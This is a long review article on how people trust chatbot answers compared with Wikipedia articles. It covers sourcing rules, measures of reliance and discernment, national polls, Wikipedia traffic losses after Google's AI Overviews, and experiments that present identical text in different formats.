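# Trust in AI answers and in encyclopedia articles: sourcing, accountability and consistency

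## What the two sources offer a reader, and how trust is measured

Wikipedia is an online encyclopedia that volunteers write and edit. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), which learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. People use both kinds of source to look up facts, and since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 researchers have been studying how far people believe each of them, and why. The results are easy to misread because psychologists, communication scholars and computer scientists measure different things under the name "trust", and because many of their experiments compare a chatbot with a search engine or a web article rather than an encyclopedia.

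### How a Wikipedia article reaches the reader

The English Wikipedia had about 7.27 million articles in November 2026. Its editors do not have to give their names or prove that they know the subject, so readers cannot rely on an author's credentials. Instead, Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that readers be able to trace everything in an article to a reliable published source. Even an editor who is certain of something may not add it until such a source has published it.

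Wikipedia's policy requires editors to put a numbered reference beside quotations, contentious statements about living people, and anything that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. For everything else, a suitable source must exist, but editors don't have to cite it. Whoever adds or restores a statement must show that a source directly supports it. Other editors can delete a sentence that lacks a required reference or mark it "citation needed", and they have another tag for references that don't support the text. Editors may not cite one Wikipedia article in another, because users write both.

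A reader can inspect the references, the warning tags and a public history of every edit, though few will do all that to check a single date.

Since March 20, 2026, Wikipedia's rules have also barred the volunteers from adding LLM text to articles. The earlier guideline only stopped editors from generating whole new articles, but the new one covers existing articles too. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that it had overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. Editors may still ask an LLM to suggest refinements to their own writing, as long as it adds no content of its own. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that reports about LLM problems had been overwhelming editors, so people had evidently been submitting such text for some time. LLMs also draw on Wikipedia, which is probably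 their most important single source of training text, and a chatbot may repeat an article's facts without naming the article.

### How a chatbot's answer reaches the reader

An LLM first learns by predicting the next word across huge amounts of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that this text is not labeled true or false, so the model gets only examples of fluent language. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows regular patterns, but a model can still give a plausible but wrong date for a little-known person's birthday, which follows no pattern.

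Later stages of training are meant to remove such errors, but they remove only some of them. OpenAI attributes much of the problem to tests that give credit only for right answers, because a guess can then raise a model's score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The two models score about the same if only right answers count, but a person relying on their replies would get wrong answers from o4-mini almost three times as often.

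Many replies now also draw on web pages. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes how this works. ChatGPT may start a search by itself when a question calls for current information, or the user can ask for one. It typically rewrites the question as one or more targeted queries and sends them to search providers. After reviewing the first results, it may send narrower queries. The reply may contain citations that link to the pages, and sometimes a "Sources" button that lists them along with other relevant links.

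Search does not eliminate the errors. *Why language models hallucinate*, the technical paper behind OpenAI's post of the same name, includes models that search and retrieve in its analysis of why errors arise. OpenAI tells users that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises them to open the source and check whether it supports the answer.

The company behind a chatbot decides how easily readers can find its sources. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* shows a version of ChatGPT in which the source list has moved from its own button to a three-dot menu. Because the design can change, the results of an experiment on one version of a chatbot may not apply to the next.

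If a chatbot did not search the web, the reader can check only its answer and its replies to further questions. If it did search, the reader can open the linked pages. In both chatbot answers and Wikipedia articles, a link shows only that a page exists, so someone still has to compare the page with the sentence. Wikipedia gives this job to the editor who adds the sentence, and anyone can object in public later. OpenAI's advice leaves it to the person who asked. That person is usually the first to read the answer, whereas a widely read Wikipedia article has already had many readers who could have spotted an error.

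### Source, medium and message

Communication researchers usually split credibility into three levels. Source credibility concerns the sender, media credibility concerns the channel, such as television or a website, and message credibility concerns the text itself. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, 2023) traces this division to work from the 1950s. In the founding experiment, in 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss attributed the same content to either a respected expert or an untrustworthy source, and people judged it very differently. Hovland and Weiss also noticed a "sleeper effect", in which messages from untrustworthy sources gained credibility as people forgot the source.

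The three levels are easy to distinguish for a newspaper, which has a reporter, a brand and an article. For Wikipedia, the sender is a crowd of mostly unknown editors, and readers recognise the site instead. For a chatbot, the sender and channel are nearly the same. Someone who says "I trust ChatGPT" may mean the model, the company or just the app on their phone.

Two of the field's measures follow from this split. *Source reputation* is how trustworthy people say a source is in general, before reading a particular text. Researchers measure it with survey questions, and the answers reflect news coverage and hearsay as well as experience. *Message credibility* is how accurate, believable and trustworthy a reader judges one text to be. Researchers measure it by showing readers the text and collecting their ratings.

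The experiment by Huschens and colleagues is a good place to see how such ratings work. In July 2023 they showed 606 English-speaking participants four short texts each, on the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate. Two of the four came from the openings of Wikipedia articles. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, had written the other two. A participant saw all four as a ChatGPT reply, as a Wikipedia page or as plain text, so the researchers could vary the look of a text separately from its origin. Participants then rated how well 11 adjectives described each text, from 1 (very poorly) to 5 (very well). The adjectives fall into four groups:

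- competence: accurate, complete, knowledgeable
- trustworthiness: honest, trustworthy, reliable
- clarity: clear, understandable, confusing (scored in reverse)
- engagement: interesting, maintaining attention

Huschens and colleagues classify competence and trustworthiness as source credibility, but they asked participants to rate the *text*, so by the definitions above all four groups of scores describe the message. The groups also overlap. Competence correlated with trustworthiness at 0.68 and with clarity at 0.64, which is consistent with readers judging a text to be accurate partly because it reads well, though a correlation cannot establish this. The researchers also removed all links and references from the Wikipedia texts. This was sensible for comparing wording, but it meant that participants never saw the sourcing that Wikipedia's own rules depend on.

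### Reliance

People may act against the attitude they report in a trust rating. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on decisions people make with AI advice. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. Someone may report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them, while someone else may distrust a system but use it because they have nothing better. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings do not show whether people follow the advice when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong.

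The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement fraction, the share of decisions in which a person's final answer matches the AI's. If people answer both before and after seeing the advice, researchers can also compute a switch fraction, the share of first answers that people change. For numerical answers, researchers can use the "weight of advice", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people move towards the advice. A person who guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway, which gives a weight of 0.5. None of the three measures takes into account whether the advice was good.

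To bring that in, researchers count right and wrong advice separately. *Overreliance* is the share of wrong answers that people adopt:

$$\text{overreliance} = \frac{\text{wrong answers adopted}}{\text{wrong answers shown}}$$

Underreliance is the same fraction for right answers that people reject.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured reliance in a setting close to looking up a fact. In August 2024 the researchers gave 308 US adults eight hard yes-or-no questions. Each question came with a reply from "Theta", a fictional LLM whose replies the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. Half the replies were wrong, and participants did not know how many. The researchers recorded whether each final answer matched Theta's, whether it was correct, how long it took and whether the participant clicked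 on a source. Participants also reported their confidence, rated the reply on seven-point scales, and could write a follow-up question.

When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation and no links, participants submitted that answer 78.2% of the time, so overreliance by the formula was 78.2%. This figure doesn't show how often Theta misled people, because much of it may come from participants who already leaned toward the wrong answer. The researchers had tested their yes-or-no questions on 50 people without any AI and kept only the questions that fewer than half answered correctly, so most people would have picked the wrong answer unaided.

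A stricter method, which Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, deals with this by looking only at cases where the advice differs from a participant's first answer. Participants answer, see the advice, then answer again. Researchers count how many people who started out wrong switched to correct advice (relative AI reliance), and how many who started out right kept their answer despite wrong advice (relative self-reliance). Raees and Papangelis found this approach in 10 of their 22 studies. It is the better test of whether advice changed anyone's mind. But it suits encyclopedias and chatbots less well than, say, a doctor with a second opinion, because people who look something up often have no first answer.

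Clicks on sources are weaker evidence of trust, because a click may come from doubt, curiosity or habit. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment rated a reply's justification lower when they had clicked on its sources than when they had not (4.58 against 5.08 out of 7). The data fit two explanations: they may have clicked because the reply was weak, or the links may have lowered their opinion of it.

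### Discernment

Suppose a website changes its layout and readers' trust goes up. Whether this is good news depends on which texts they now trust more. The same problem troubles research on misinformation, where, as the meta-analysis *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* notes, an intervention may lower the credibility of true and false items together. Many researchers therefore prefer a difference:

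$$\text{discernment} = \text{mean rating of accurate texts} - \text{mean rating of inaccurate texts}$$

An invented example shows how far this can differ from average trust. Two groups of readers rate the same texts, half of them accurate and half flawed, on a scale from 1 to 7. One group reads them in format A and the other in format B.

| Invented ratings | Accurate texts | Flawed texts | Average | Discernment |
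|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format A | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Format B | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 0.4 |

Readers trust format B more than format A, by 5.4 to 5.0, but nearly all of the difference comes from the flawed texts, which score 0.7 points higher in B, while the accurate ones score 0.1 higher. Reporting only the average would make B look more credible and hide the fact that its readers are worse at telling good texts from bad. The average also depends on the mix of texts. If nine in ten were accurate, A would score 5.40 and B 5.56, so the gap would shrink from 0.4 to 0.16 even if readers judged every text the same way. Discernment would stay at 1.0 for A and 0.4 for B.

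The same subtraction works for behaviour. Kim and colleagues' participants agreed with Theta's bare answers 67.2% of the time when the answers were right and 78.2% of the time when they were wrong, a difference of −11 percentage points. The researchers put this down to their choice of questions, in which the wrong answer tended to sound more plausible.

Most of what researchers know about discernment comes from news. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants from 40 countries and found that people rated true news 1.12 standard deviations above false news. Studies that offered a plain yes or no found less discernment than studies with four-point scales, so scores from experiments with different scales are hard to compare. Comparison is also difficult because errors differ in size. A fact-checked false headline is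 false as a whole, while a flawed encyclopedia text may be right in nine sentences and give a wrong year in the tenth. A reader who marks that text down only slightly may be judging it fairly.

There is also a more basic objection. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, point to the role of response criteria, that is, how much it takes before a person will call something believable. Signal detection theory, a method for separating ability from such leanings, uses this measure of ability in place of a plain difference:

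$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here *H* is the share of accurate texts a reader accepts, *F* is the share of inaccurate texts the reader accepts, and *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. In another invented example, cautious readers accept 69% of the accurate texts and 31% of the inaccurate ones, a difference of 38 points. Generous readers accept 98% and 84%, a difference of 14 points. *d′* is about 1 for both groups, even though the plain difference makes the cautious readers look far more discerning.

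This could affect the formats in the table too. Readers of format B gave higher ratings throughout, so some of their lower discernment might come from generosity rather than trouble spotting errors. Checking this would require the individual ratings, not just the four averages. Pfänder and Altay had individual ratings for some of their studies, and in those studies their main findings also held under *d′*.

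## Which source people say they trust, and which they use

*A new future of information retrieval?* (Hoem and Ervik, 2025) describes a large survey experiment at the Norwegian School of Economics that measured six kinds of trust in ChatGPT, Google and Wikipedia. Ability, benevolence and integrity come from older research on trust. Functionality, helpfulness and reliability are adaptations for technology, because it makes less sense to ask whether a tool means well.

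People rated ChatGPT as more helpful than Wikipedia but saw no major difference between the two in functionality or reliability. They rated Google as more functional and reliable than ChatGPT, but equally helpful. Ratings of ability, benevolence and integrity did not differ significantly between the three.

So Wikipedia's sourcing rules did not give it a clearly better reputation than ChatGPT. It would be a weak finding to lean on, though.

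Hoem and Ervik's summary gives no effect sizes, and a difference that isn't statistically significant may still exist. "Reliable" is also ambiguous when applied to technology, because a tool can work every time and still get facts wrong. What people say about a source in general can also contradict how they rate its texts.

Hoem and Ervik also tested a warning that ChatGPT may give incorrect information and found that it had no measurable effect on trust. People who had used a tool often and for a long time trusted it more. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, found the same link between frequent use and trust among 115 UK students, while students who said they understood how LLMs work trusted ChatGPT less. Surveys like these can't show whether use or trust comes first, since people also use a tool more because they trust it. If familiarity does raise trust,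 some of Google's lead in trust over ChatGPT may come from its 25-year head start.

### The reasons people give

*Do We Trust ChatGPT as much as Google Search and Wikipedia?* (Jung, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports on focus groups and interviews with 14 people. Participants' trust depended mainly on whether they thought someone was vetting the information, which the researchers call "perceived gatekeeping", and whether the information seemed complete. Interactivity and crowdsourcing also mattered.

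Yongnam Jung and S. Shyam Sundar, two of the researchers, explained participants' reasons for each source in Penn State News' *Q&A*. Participants trusted Wikipedia because anyone can edit it, so they expected somebody to correct mistakes. They liked Google's variety of results and its labels on advertisements. They liked that using ChatGPT was close to having a human conversation, and they used it to look things up, but they were sceptical of its answers because, unlike Google and Wikipedia, it gave no references.

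That objection is dated because ChatGPT can now search the web and link to pages. Someone with the same standards might judge it differently today. The participants were also unusual in that, as Sundar notes, most were in higher education and had heard a great deal about the failings of generative AI. Fourteen interviews can show what reasons people have, but not how common each reason is.

### Health questions

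Participants in *Trusting the Search*, a laboratory study by Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), were less sceptical of ChatGPT. The 21 participants, 15 of them aged 18 to 24, each looked up six health questions, such as how to lower your heart rate, three with Google and three with ChatGPT. ChatGPT ran a July 2023 version of GPT-4 that could not browse the web. After each question, participants rated their agreement with 11 statements about the information they had found, such as "The information appears to be objective", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

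Participants trusted ChatGPT's information more than Google's, with average ratings of 4.05 and 3.77. They also trusted ChatGPT more as a tool (3.58, against 3.31 for Google). But they were no more inclined to use it for health questions in future (3.52, against 3.57 for Google).

In interviews, participants praised ChatGPT's well-organised answers, and ten complained about commercial content in Google's results. One came to distrust ChatGPT after finding that every article identifier it supplied was wrong. Many said they trusted official sites, such as the website of Britain's National Health Service.

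Sun and colleagues did not include Wikipedia, so their result shouldn't be applied to it. A Google user has to choose pages from a list, some of them commercial, and put an answer together. An encyclopedia article is a single organised text without advertisements, so two of the reasons for preferring ChatGPT to Google largely don't apply.

Yun and Bickmore (2025) asked 297 online crowd workers where they got health information. Nearly all (98%) used search engines, 68% used health websites and 21% used chatbots. Their trust in the information varied little between types of source. But only about 48% of the chatbot users said they had followed the advice and 19% said they had cross-checked it, both lower than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media.

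This combination is odd, because we would expect people who doubt advice to check it more. Perhaps many of them asked out of curiosity and weren't going to base a decision on the answer. Only 63 people in the survey had used a chatbot for health information, so the percentages are rough. Use has probably grown since. In a newer poll by KFF, a US health policy organisation, 29% of adults said they used AI for health information at least monthly.

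### What larger polls found

National polls have much bigger samples, but their headline figures for trust in AI range from 9% to 47%. The lowest comes from AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), which used a panel recruited by random sampling. The highest comes from YouGov (2026). Two other surveys fall in between. GovTech's *Do Americans trust AI more than they trust the government?* describes one by the firm Proof Strategies, and Search Engine Journal's *Only 28% Of Americans Trust AI Search* covers the other, a second YouGov survey, on web search.

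| Poll | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, July–August 2026 | 1,036 US adults | How confident are you that information from AI, chatbots or search results is reliable and factual? (paraphrased) | 9% extremely or very; 49% not very or not at all |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | 1,099 US adult citizens | How much do you trust AI to "provide accurate information"? | 47% a great deal or a fair amount; 45% not much or not at all |
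| Proof Strategies, November 2025 | 1,501 US adults | Do you trust AI searches to provide reliable information? (paraphrased) | 37% yes |
| YouGov search survey, 2026 | US online searchers | Do you trust information from an AI assistant? (paraphrased) | 28% yes |

The 9% and 47% figures differ mostly because the pollsters counted different answers as trust. AP-NORC's 9% leaves out everyone who gave a middling answer, whereas YouGov's 47% includes people who trust AI "a fair amount". The negative answers are close, at 49% and 45%. Americans seem to be split roughly in half over whether to trust AI, and few trust it strongly. Only 10% of YouGov's respondents trusted AI "a great deal" to be accurate.

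None of these figures has an equivalent for Wikipedia. The closest comparison is with search engines, since 70% of the online searchers in YouGov's second survey trusted them and 28% trusted AI assistants. This comparison is less clear than it looks, because Google now often puts an LLM's answer at the top of its results, so people who say they trust search engines but not AI may be reading AI answers every day.

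Survey results also depend on who is asked. According to Search Engine Journal, the US had the lowest use of AI for search among the 19 markets in YouGov's survey, at 48%, compared with 89% in India, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates, so American polls are a poor guide to the rest of the world. Users also differ from the general public. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 44% of active users trust AI-generated news. In that international survey, 10% of people used chatbots for news each week.

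### Visits to Wikipedia

Wikipedia's readership figures record what people do, but they may not settle what surveys leave open. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, reported that human page views were down roughly 8% from the same months of 2024. Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25* notes that the foundation attributed the trend to generative AI and AI summaries in search results.

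Over the past decade, people viewed Wikipedia articles about 508 million times a day on average. Bots added more than 88 billion views in 2025, or roughly 240 million a day, so mistaking bots for people, or people for bots, could noticeably change the human total.

Other information sites have lost traffic too. DataReportal's *Digital 2025* (2025) cites estimates from the web analytics company Similarweb that Wikipedia's monthly visits were 22.7% lower in March 2025 than in March 2022. Traffic also fell at 36 of the 50 information sites in the analysis. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study by Padilla, Lam, Hollenbeck and Lambrecht in which Wikipedia appeared unaffected by the first wave of chatbot use in 2023. The researchers suggested that a model that invents facts cannot replace an authoritative source.

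Researchers got a better test in May 2024, when Google made AI Overviews, LLM-written answers above the ordinary search results, a standard part of search in the US. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used Wikimedia's monthly counts for each article to estimate how this affected visits to English Wikipedia from outside search engines. It compared about 500,000 English articles with their German versions, and about 531,000 with their French versions.

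The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose search visits to the English article on volcanoes fall by 7% while visits to the German one fall by 2%. The 2% is attributed to general changes in interest in volcanoes, and the remaining 5% or so to AI Overviews. This works only if visits to the two editions would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

Search visits to the English edition fell by 5.45% relative to the German edition and by 4.82% relative to the French, or about 100 million fewer visits a month. The researchers repeated the analysis as if AI Overviews had arrived in March 2024, two months early, and found no significant effect, so the English edition does not seem to have already been losing search visits relative to the others. The estimates average over all search visits, including those from countries without AI Overviews and from searches where none appeared,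 so the loss per search that showed one is probably larger.

An earlier version of the same paper, from April 2026, put the loss at about 15%, and people still cite that figure. That version used all page views, not just visits from search, and compared English with Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. More importantly, its main model compared changes in the number of views, not percentage changes. The average English article in the sample lost 242 daily views, while the average article in the other languages, which already had far fewer readers, lost about 21. Nearly all of the English decline therefore counted as an effect of AI Overviews. In percentage terms, the Hindi and Indonesian articles lost more (38% and 27%) than the English ones (17%).

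The later version compares proportional changes, and its 5% estimate is more credible. That estimate still depends on which language is used for comparison. A further comparison with Japanese over a shorter period gave 16.5%, but Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treat this only as support for the direction of the effect.

Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes the use of referrals as the measure. Reid (2025), Google's head of search, had set out the company's general position a year earlier in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, writing that people were happier with the new search and were searching more than ever. Social Media Today quotes the post's central claim, that total clicks from Google to websites had been "relatively stable year-over-year".

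Google's claim and the 5% estimate can both be true, because total clicks across the web can hold steady while one site gets fewer. If people search more while total clicks stay level, the average search must lead to fewer clicks.

### Why visits can fall while trust does not

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's estimate is, if anything, evidence against treating visits as a measure of trust. In May 2024, Google changed the layout of its search page. A much simpler explanation than a loss of trust is that people saw an answer before they reached the link and stopped there. A loss of trust would explain the result only if readers of English Wikipedia had turned against it at about the same time, while readers of the German and French editions had not.

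Google chooses which searches get an AI Overview, and *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) notes that the overview appears above all other results. Users can therefore get an AI answer without choosing it over Wikipedia, or even wanting one. In YouGov's search survey, 69% of online searchers said they started with a search engine when they had a specific question, and 16% said they started with AI. Some of the 69% will also have got an AI answer from the search engine.

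That answer may well come from Wikipedia. According to Search Engine Journal's summary, a Pew study of browsing by more than 900 US adults found that links to Wikipedia were somewhat more common in AI summaries than in standard search results. A person who is satisfied with a summary of a Wikipedia article, and sees Wikipedia named beside it, may trust Wikipedia as much as ever even though Wikimedia's servers record no visit.

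Convenience would also explain which articles lose readers. In the April version of their paper, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found the largest relative declines for articles on culture and much smaller ones for science and technology. One sentence can give a film's release date, but explaining how vaccines work takes more. The problems with that version's 15% figure make this pattern less certain too, but it is hard to see why a general loss of trust in Wikipedia would affect its science articles so much less.

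Radsch (2026) reports in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, an opinion piece critical of Google, that AI Overviews cut clicks to publishers by about 40% in an experiment by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen, but did not measurably improve how people rated the quality of search or the ease of finding information. The experiment did not measure trust in the sites that lost the clicks.

Growing use of chatbots is also a poor measure of trust in them. Jung's participants used ChatGPT to look things up even though they doubted its answers. In YouGov's search survey, 48% of Americans used AI for search, but only 28% of online searchers trusted what an AI assistant told them.

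## How the same text is judged as a chatbot reply and as an encyclopedia page

ChatGPT and Wikipedia describe appendicitis in different words, so if readers believe one more than the other, the writing may be responsible rather than the format. Three sets of experiments separate the two by showing people identical wording in more than one format. In one set, format made no difference. In the other two, people tended to find false statements more believable in a chatbot reply than on a static page, though the evidence for ChatGPT and Wikipedia specifically is weaker than the headlines suggest.

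Other comparisons are harder to interpret. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), for instance, one group saw LLM answers presented as AI output, and another saw LLM answers laid out like a Google snippet. The researchers also told the second group that no AI had written the answers, so any difference in trust could come from the layout, the label or both.

### Correct texts in still images

Huschens and colleagues found that layout made practically no difference. The median trustworthiness rating was 4.25 out of 5 whether people saw a ChatGPT window, a Wikipedia page or plain text. The median competence ratings were 4.25, 4.33 and 4.29 respectively, with no statistical evidence of a difference (p = 0.998). Reading times and mistakes on the comprehension questions didn't differ either.

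Who had written the text mattered more. Participants rated ChatGPT's texts clearer than Wikipedia's (median 4.50 against 4.33) and somewhat more engaging. They also read ChatGPT's texts about 5% faster per word, without making more mistakes afterwards. But they did not find them more competent or trustworthy.

The null result for layout has a narrow scope. All the texts were on uncontroversial topics and Huschens and colleagues found no major mistakes in them, so the study can't measure how well readers distinguish accurate texts from inaccurate ones. Participants looked at still images instead of talking with a chatbot. The researchers had also asked ChatGPT to write "a dictionary article" on each topic, so even the ChatGPT texts shown in a chat window were encyclopedia entries. The Wikipedia pages were shown without their references, so nobody judged an article with citations.

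Another limitation is that, with about 200 people per layout, a study like this would miss a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations roughly half the time. The ratings were so similar that a large effect on correct texts is very unlikely, but the study could have missed a small one.

### Texts with planted errors

In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) report two experiments with UK adults, one in June 2023 (556 people after exclusions) and one that October (666). They put errors into half of their texts. They preregistered both experiments, filing their predictions and planned analyses before collecting the data.

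Participants got short answers to general-knowledge questions such as "What is appendicitis?" and "How many people died when the Titanic sank?". Each person saw or heard all the answers in one of three formats:

- a screenshot of a Wikipedia page
- a screen recording in which ChatGPT typed out the reply
- a video in which Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, spoke it

The content was the same in all three. The researchers wrote the accurate answers by shortening Wikipedia articles and other reliable texts, then made flawed versions with two to four errors each. Some errors were wrong facts, and others were contradictions that a reader could catch without knowing the subject. For example, the flawed answer about meeting a wolf correctly recommended making loud noises, but said the point was to avoid being noticed. Every participant got accurate answers on half the topics and flawed ones on the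 rest, and rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was.

In both experiments, people rated accurate answers higher than flawed ones, and rated answers from Alexa as more credible than the same answers on the static page. Anderl and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT-style replies were also more credible than the static page. When the variation due to other factors is set aside, format explained about 11% of the variation in ratings in the first experiment but only 3% in the second.

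The results for discernment, the gap between ratings of accurate and flawed answers, were less tidy:

| Comparison | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa and static page | Lower with Alexa (p < 0.001) | Lower with Alexa (p = 0.008) |
| ChatGPT-style reply and static page | No significant difference (p = 0.212) | Lower with ChatGPT-style reply (p = 0.029) |
| Alexa and ChatGPT-style reply | Lower with Alexa (p = 0.02) | No significant difference (p = 0.665) |

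According to the paper's abstract, people detected inaccuracies better in static text than with either kind of agent. Both experiments support this for Alexa, but only the second supports it for ChatGPT, and by a small margin.

The ChatGPT result could still reflect a real effect. If that effect is small, it will reach significance in some experiments and miss it in others. The researchers had also noticed the pattern while exploring the first set of data and registered it as a prediction before collecting the second, so they didn't pick it out after the fact.

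The change in questions between the experiments probably doesn't explain the gap. The researchers dropped two of the six topics, the wolf and the number of bones in the human body. In the first experiment, people who got the bones answer from ChatGPT or Alexa rated the flawed version slightly above the accurate one. Removing that question should have raised the chatbot's discernment score, but the gap still appeared.

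It is unclear whether the mock Wikipedia pages showed references. Anderl and colleagues edited the HTML of real articles, replacing the article text with their own, and do not say what happened to the numbered references. Bayer (2024), reviewing the study for Wikipedia's community newspaper in *Simulated Wikipedia seen as less credible than ChatGPT and Alexa in experiment*, describes the texts as resembling the opening or another part of an article and doesn't mention references either. Even if some were visible, participants saw a screenshot and could not open them. So neither this experiment nor the one by Huschens and colleagues tests a properly sourced article.

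### Less credible on the page, more trusted in general

In the second experiment, half the participants saw versions without names or logos. Their ratings of the generic encyclopedia page, chatbot and voice assistant followed the same pattern as the ratings of Wikipedia, ChatGPT and Alexa, so the name "Wikipedia" did not cause the Wikipedia page's lower ratings.

At the end of each experiment, Anderl and colleagues asked people how trustworthy they found different sources in general, using brand names in the first experiment and generic terms in the second. Both times, people rated online encyclopedias the most trustworthy, the reverse of how they had just rated the texts. Ratings of chatbots and voice assistants did not differ significantly.

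The researchers had not planned this comparison, and it rests on a single question. Hoem and Ervik's Norwegian survey, described earlier, did not find a clear lead for Wikipedia on general trust. Still, the reversal occurred in both British experiments. One possible explanation is that each participant saw only one format, so those rating a ChatGPT answer had no Wikipedia page to compare it with, whereas the general question named several sources and invited that comparison. People may believe that encyclopedias are more reliable than chatbots but not think of it while reading an answer about appendicitis.

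Another reason not to count the lower ratings against Wikipedia is that the static page lost credibility largely because its readers noticed more of its errors. Anderl and colleagues write that differences in discernment strongly drove the effects of format. Half the answers contained several errors in a few sentences, far more than a reader would normally find in an encyclopedia. With a more realistic mix of texts, the page's average rating should drop less.

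During the experiments, 44 people in the first study and 50 in the second looked up information online, about 7% of participants each time. The researchers excluded them from the analysis. The share who looked things up did not differ significantly between the chatbot and the other formats.

### False health claims

Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, found a larger gap. But their static page was an online article with a photograph and sharing buttons, not an encyclopedia entry.

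In the study, 405 people, 80% of them women and recruited mainly through a university, read four short health texts in Polish. Two texts agreed with a fact-checking service's verdicts: warm foot baths can help to reduce a fever, and vitamin C supplements do not prevent infections. The other two were false. One promoted urine therapy, and the other claimed that 80% of patients with high blood pressure don't need medication. Each participant saw all four texts in the same format, as still images of online articles, ChatGPT conversations or forum posts, and rated the credibility of each text from 1 to 5.

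| Format | True texts | False texts | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

Format had no significant effect on scores for the true texts, but the false texts scored 0.39 points higher in a ChatGPT conversation than in an article, and discernment fell by almost half. The averages over all four texts don't show this effect, since they did not differ significantly between the article (2.67) and the ChatGPT conversation (2.82).

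These numbers also help answer Higham and colleagues' objection that a lower difference score may only reflect more generous readers. More generous readers should have rated the true texts higher as well. They didn't, although the true texts scored only a little above 3 out of 5, which left plenty of room for higher ratings.

The chat format weakened participants' disbelief in the false texts, but the average rating of these texts was still below the midpoint of 3 in all three formats.

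False claims were more credible in a forum post, supposedly written by a person, than in a ChatGPT conversation (p = 0.032), which makes it harder to attribute their credibility to AI. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero included the forum because it is conversational but involves no AI. If false claims gain credibility there too, the conversational format may be the cause.

The formats differed in more than whether they were conversational. The forum page showed voting controls and a username that hinted at health expertise, either of which could make a false claim more believable. The article had a photograph and a row of sharing buttons above its text, which may have made the promotion of urine therapy look like clickbait. In that case the article lost credibility rather than the chat gaining it, and the result would reveal little about Wikipedia, which has no such buttons. Zalass-Knyziak and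 Cantarero acknowledge that their results apply to the formats as people meet them online, not to conversational structure alone. They tested only two false claims, so something particular to urine therapy or blood pressure may also have produced much of the gap.

Among people who saw the ChatGPT version, how often they used LLMs was practically uncorrelated with how credible they found the texts (r = 0.01). This held for the true and the false texts separately.

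### What might make a chat more convincing

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in a conversation expect each other to try to say what is true. Anderl and colleagues suspected that a reply appearing word by word prompts the same expectation, even when a machine produces it. They therefore measured *social presence*, the feeling of interacting with an intelligent being. They also measured *processing fluency* (how easy the answers were to understand), enjoyment, and self-reported mental effort.

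| Average rating | ChatGPT-style reply, experiment 1 | Static page, experiment 1 | ChatGPT-style reply, experiment 2 | Static page, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social presence (1–7) | 3.72 | 2.49 | 3.53 | 2.56 |
| Ease of understanding (1–7) | 5.95 | 5.97 | 5.77 | 5.90 |
| Enjoyment (1–7) | 4.96 | 5.24 | 4.99 | 4.53 |
| Mental effort (0–100) | 85.1 | 85.9 | 75.2 | 72.8 |

*Ease of understanding* did not differ significantly between the ChatGPT-style reply and the static page, which is unsurprising because the words were the same. So fluency can't explain why people judged the two differently here.

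Outside the laboratory, chatbots and encyclopedias use different wording, and chatbots often write more clearly, but this probably doesn't make people believe them much more. In the experiment by Huschens and colleagues, ratings of clarity and competence were correlated, but when ChatGPT's wording raised the clarity ratings, ratings of competence and trustworthiness did not change. *From complexity to clarity* describes a stronger test, in which people read either scientists' published summaries from the journal *PNAS* or simpler versions written by a GPT model. The simpler versions scored about 1.1 points higher for clarity. They were only marginally more credible (p = 0.099), the difference in trustworthiness was not significant, and readers thought them less intelligent.

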